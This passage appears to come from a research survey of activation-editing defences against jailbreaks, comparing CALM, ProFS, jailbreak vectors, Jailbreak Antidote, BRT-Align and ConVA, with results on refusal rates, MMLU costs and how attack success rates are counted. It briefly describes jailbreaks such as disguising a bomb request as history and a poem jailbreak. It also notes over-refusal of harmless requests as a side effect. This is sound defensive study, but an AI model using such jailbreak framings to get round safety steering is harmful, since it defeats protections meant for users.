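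Averaged over all tokens, the classifiers' scores at layer 1 were 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.79 when it forbade the concept, and 0.76 when it asked for it. The higher scores are unsurprising, since a prompt that says "do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". Two other results are more informative. Scores also rose when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. And when the classifiers used just the last token, the forbidden concept stood out most around layer 3 (0.67 against 0.39) and less in deeper layers.

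The instruction stopped the model from naming the concept, which it did in 48% of its answers when asked to and in none when forbidden. But the answers it gave when forbidden were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than its answers to neutral prompts, by 0.012 on a similarity score. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

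This experiment tested prompts and did not edit hidden states. A last-layer edit leaves the earlier states unchanged for the same text, so we already know that the concept persists in them. The experiment may still be relevant because of the small shift in meaning it found. If a persisting concept can influence the choice of words around a forbidden one, an edit that suppresses "bomb" might leave the model writing about the same thing with "device" or "charge". A projection should handle this better than a ban on single words, because it also lowers the scores of related words. Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether the persisting representations cause the shift or only accompany it.

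### Defences that act earlier

Several defences use earlier layers to make a model refuse or to steer it away from harmful text. The table compares them with CALM and ProFS.

| Method | Layers | Operation | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Last | Removes directions | Every token |
| ProFS | Middle to last | Removes directions from the weights | Permanently |
| Jailbreak vectors (Ball and colleagues) | One middle layer | Subtracts a vector | Every token |
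| Jailbreak Antidote | Selected layers | Adds a vector to about 5% of the coordinates | Last token of the prompt |
| BRT-Align | Layer 20 | Searches for a vector to add | Tokens that a monitor flags |

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most use of editing earlier layers. It collects the hidden states at the last token of harmful and benign prompts. In each selected layer, it finds the direction along which these states vary most, treats it as the safety direction, and sets all but its largest coordinates to zero. For a new prompt, it adds the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state of the last token.

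The tokens of the answer can attend to a state edited at an earlier layer, so one edit can influence the whole answer. In the paper's illustration, a user asks how people "used to" create explosives, a jailbreak that disguises a request as a question about history. As the edit gets stronger, the probability that Llama 3.1 starts with "Sorry" rises from 32% to 76% and then to 97%. The same kind of edit after the last layer could also produce "Sorry", but it would influence the rest of the answer only through that word.

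Shen and colleagues plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 at several depths. Harmful and benign prompts were mixed together at layer 4 but formed separate groups in deeper layers, with jailbreak prompts between them. This fits the weak results that Ball and colleagues got at layer 4, since an edit there can hardly use a separation that appears only in deeper layers.

They also found that editing 5% of the coordinates worked about as well as editing all of them, and concluded that models store safety information in a small part of the hidden state. A simpler explanation may be that the two edits are nearly the same. If the largest 5% of the coordinates hold 80% of the vector's squared length, a vector that keeps only those coordinates has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the full one.

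They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights against ten kinds of jailbreak, and compared their method with six other defences. They report that it balanced safety and usefulness better than the others. The balance depends on α, because a stronger edit also makes the model refuse more harmless borderline requests.

#### The cost to ordinary answers

Editing middle layers can still have side effects. The jailbreak vectors blocked nearly every attack on Qwen1.5 14B, but its MMLU score fell by 16 percentage points. The Llama models lost up to 5 points, and Vicuna and MPT lost up to 2.8. MMLU doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which were a problem in the TRACE experiments that added a refusal direction.

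When to edit can matter as much as which layer to edit. ConVA uses a separate classifier as a gate, so it steers only when a prompt relates to the value. Jin and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on four MMLU subjects unrelated to any of the values. The unedited model scored 47.6%, and ConVA scored 45.5% with the gate but 27.2% without it. The ungated score was barely better than guessing among four options, even though the edit avoided the last five layers. A similar gate could probably help CALM.

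#### Why the results don't give a ranking

Comparing success rates across papers is an unreliable way to pick the best layer, because the same method can give very different results in different papers. ConVA without its gate lost 20 points in one paper, but when Yang, Wang and colleagues ran the same version on Llama 3 8B, MMLU fell only from 65.7% to 64.1%. The two papers used different models and different sets of questions, and either difference could explain the gap.

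Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Ball and colleagues start from 100% because they selected jailbreaks that had already worked, while most benchmarks count every attempt. The poem jailbreak succeeded on 30% of requests to Qwen. If a defence let through 5% of those successes, the attack success rate over all requests would be 1.5%, assuming the defence didn't cause any other attacks to succeed. Selection also makes weak defences look more effective. Random vectors alone lowered the rate to between 57% and 85% in the main tests, so a method that lowers it from 100% to 60% may only be adding noise.

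A fair comparison would use the same model, directions and attacks, and change only the layer. Equal multipliers wouldn't make the edits equally strong, so researchers would need to adjust the multiplier at each layer until every edit changed the model's probabilities on harmless text by the same amount. They would also need to run the comparison on both an ordinary chat model and its abliterated version, because only the ordinary model has refusals that an early edit could destroy.
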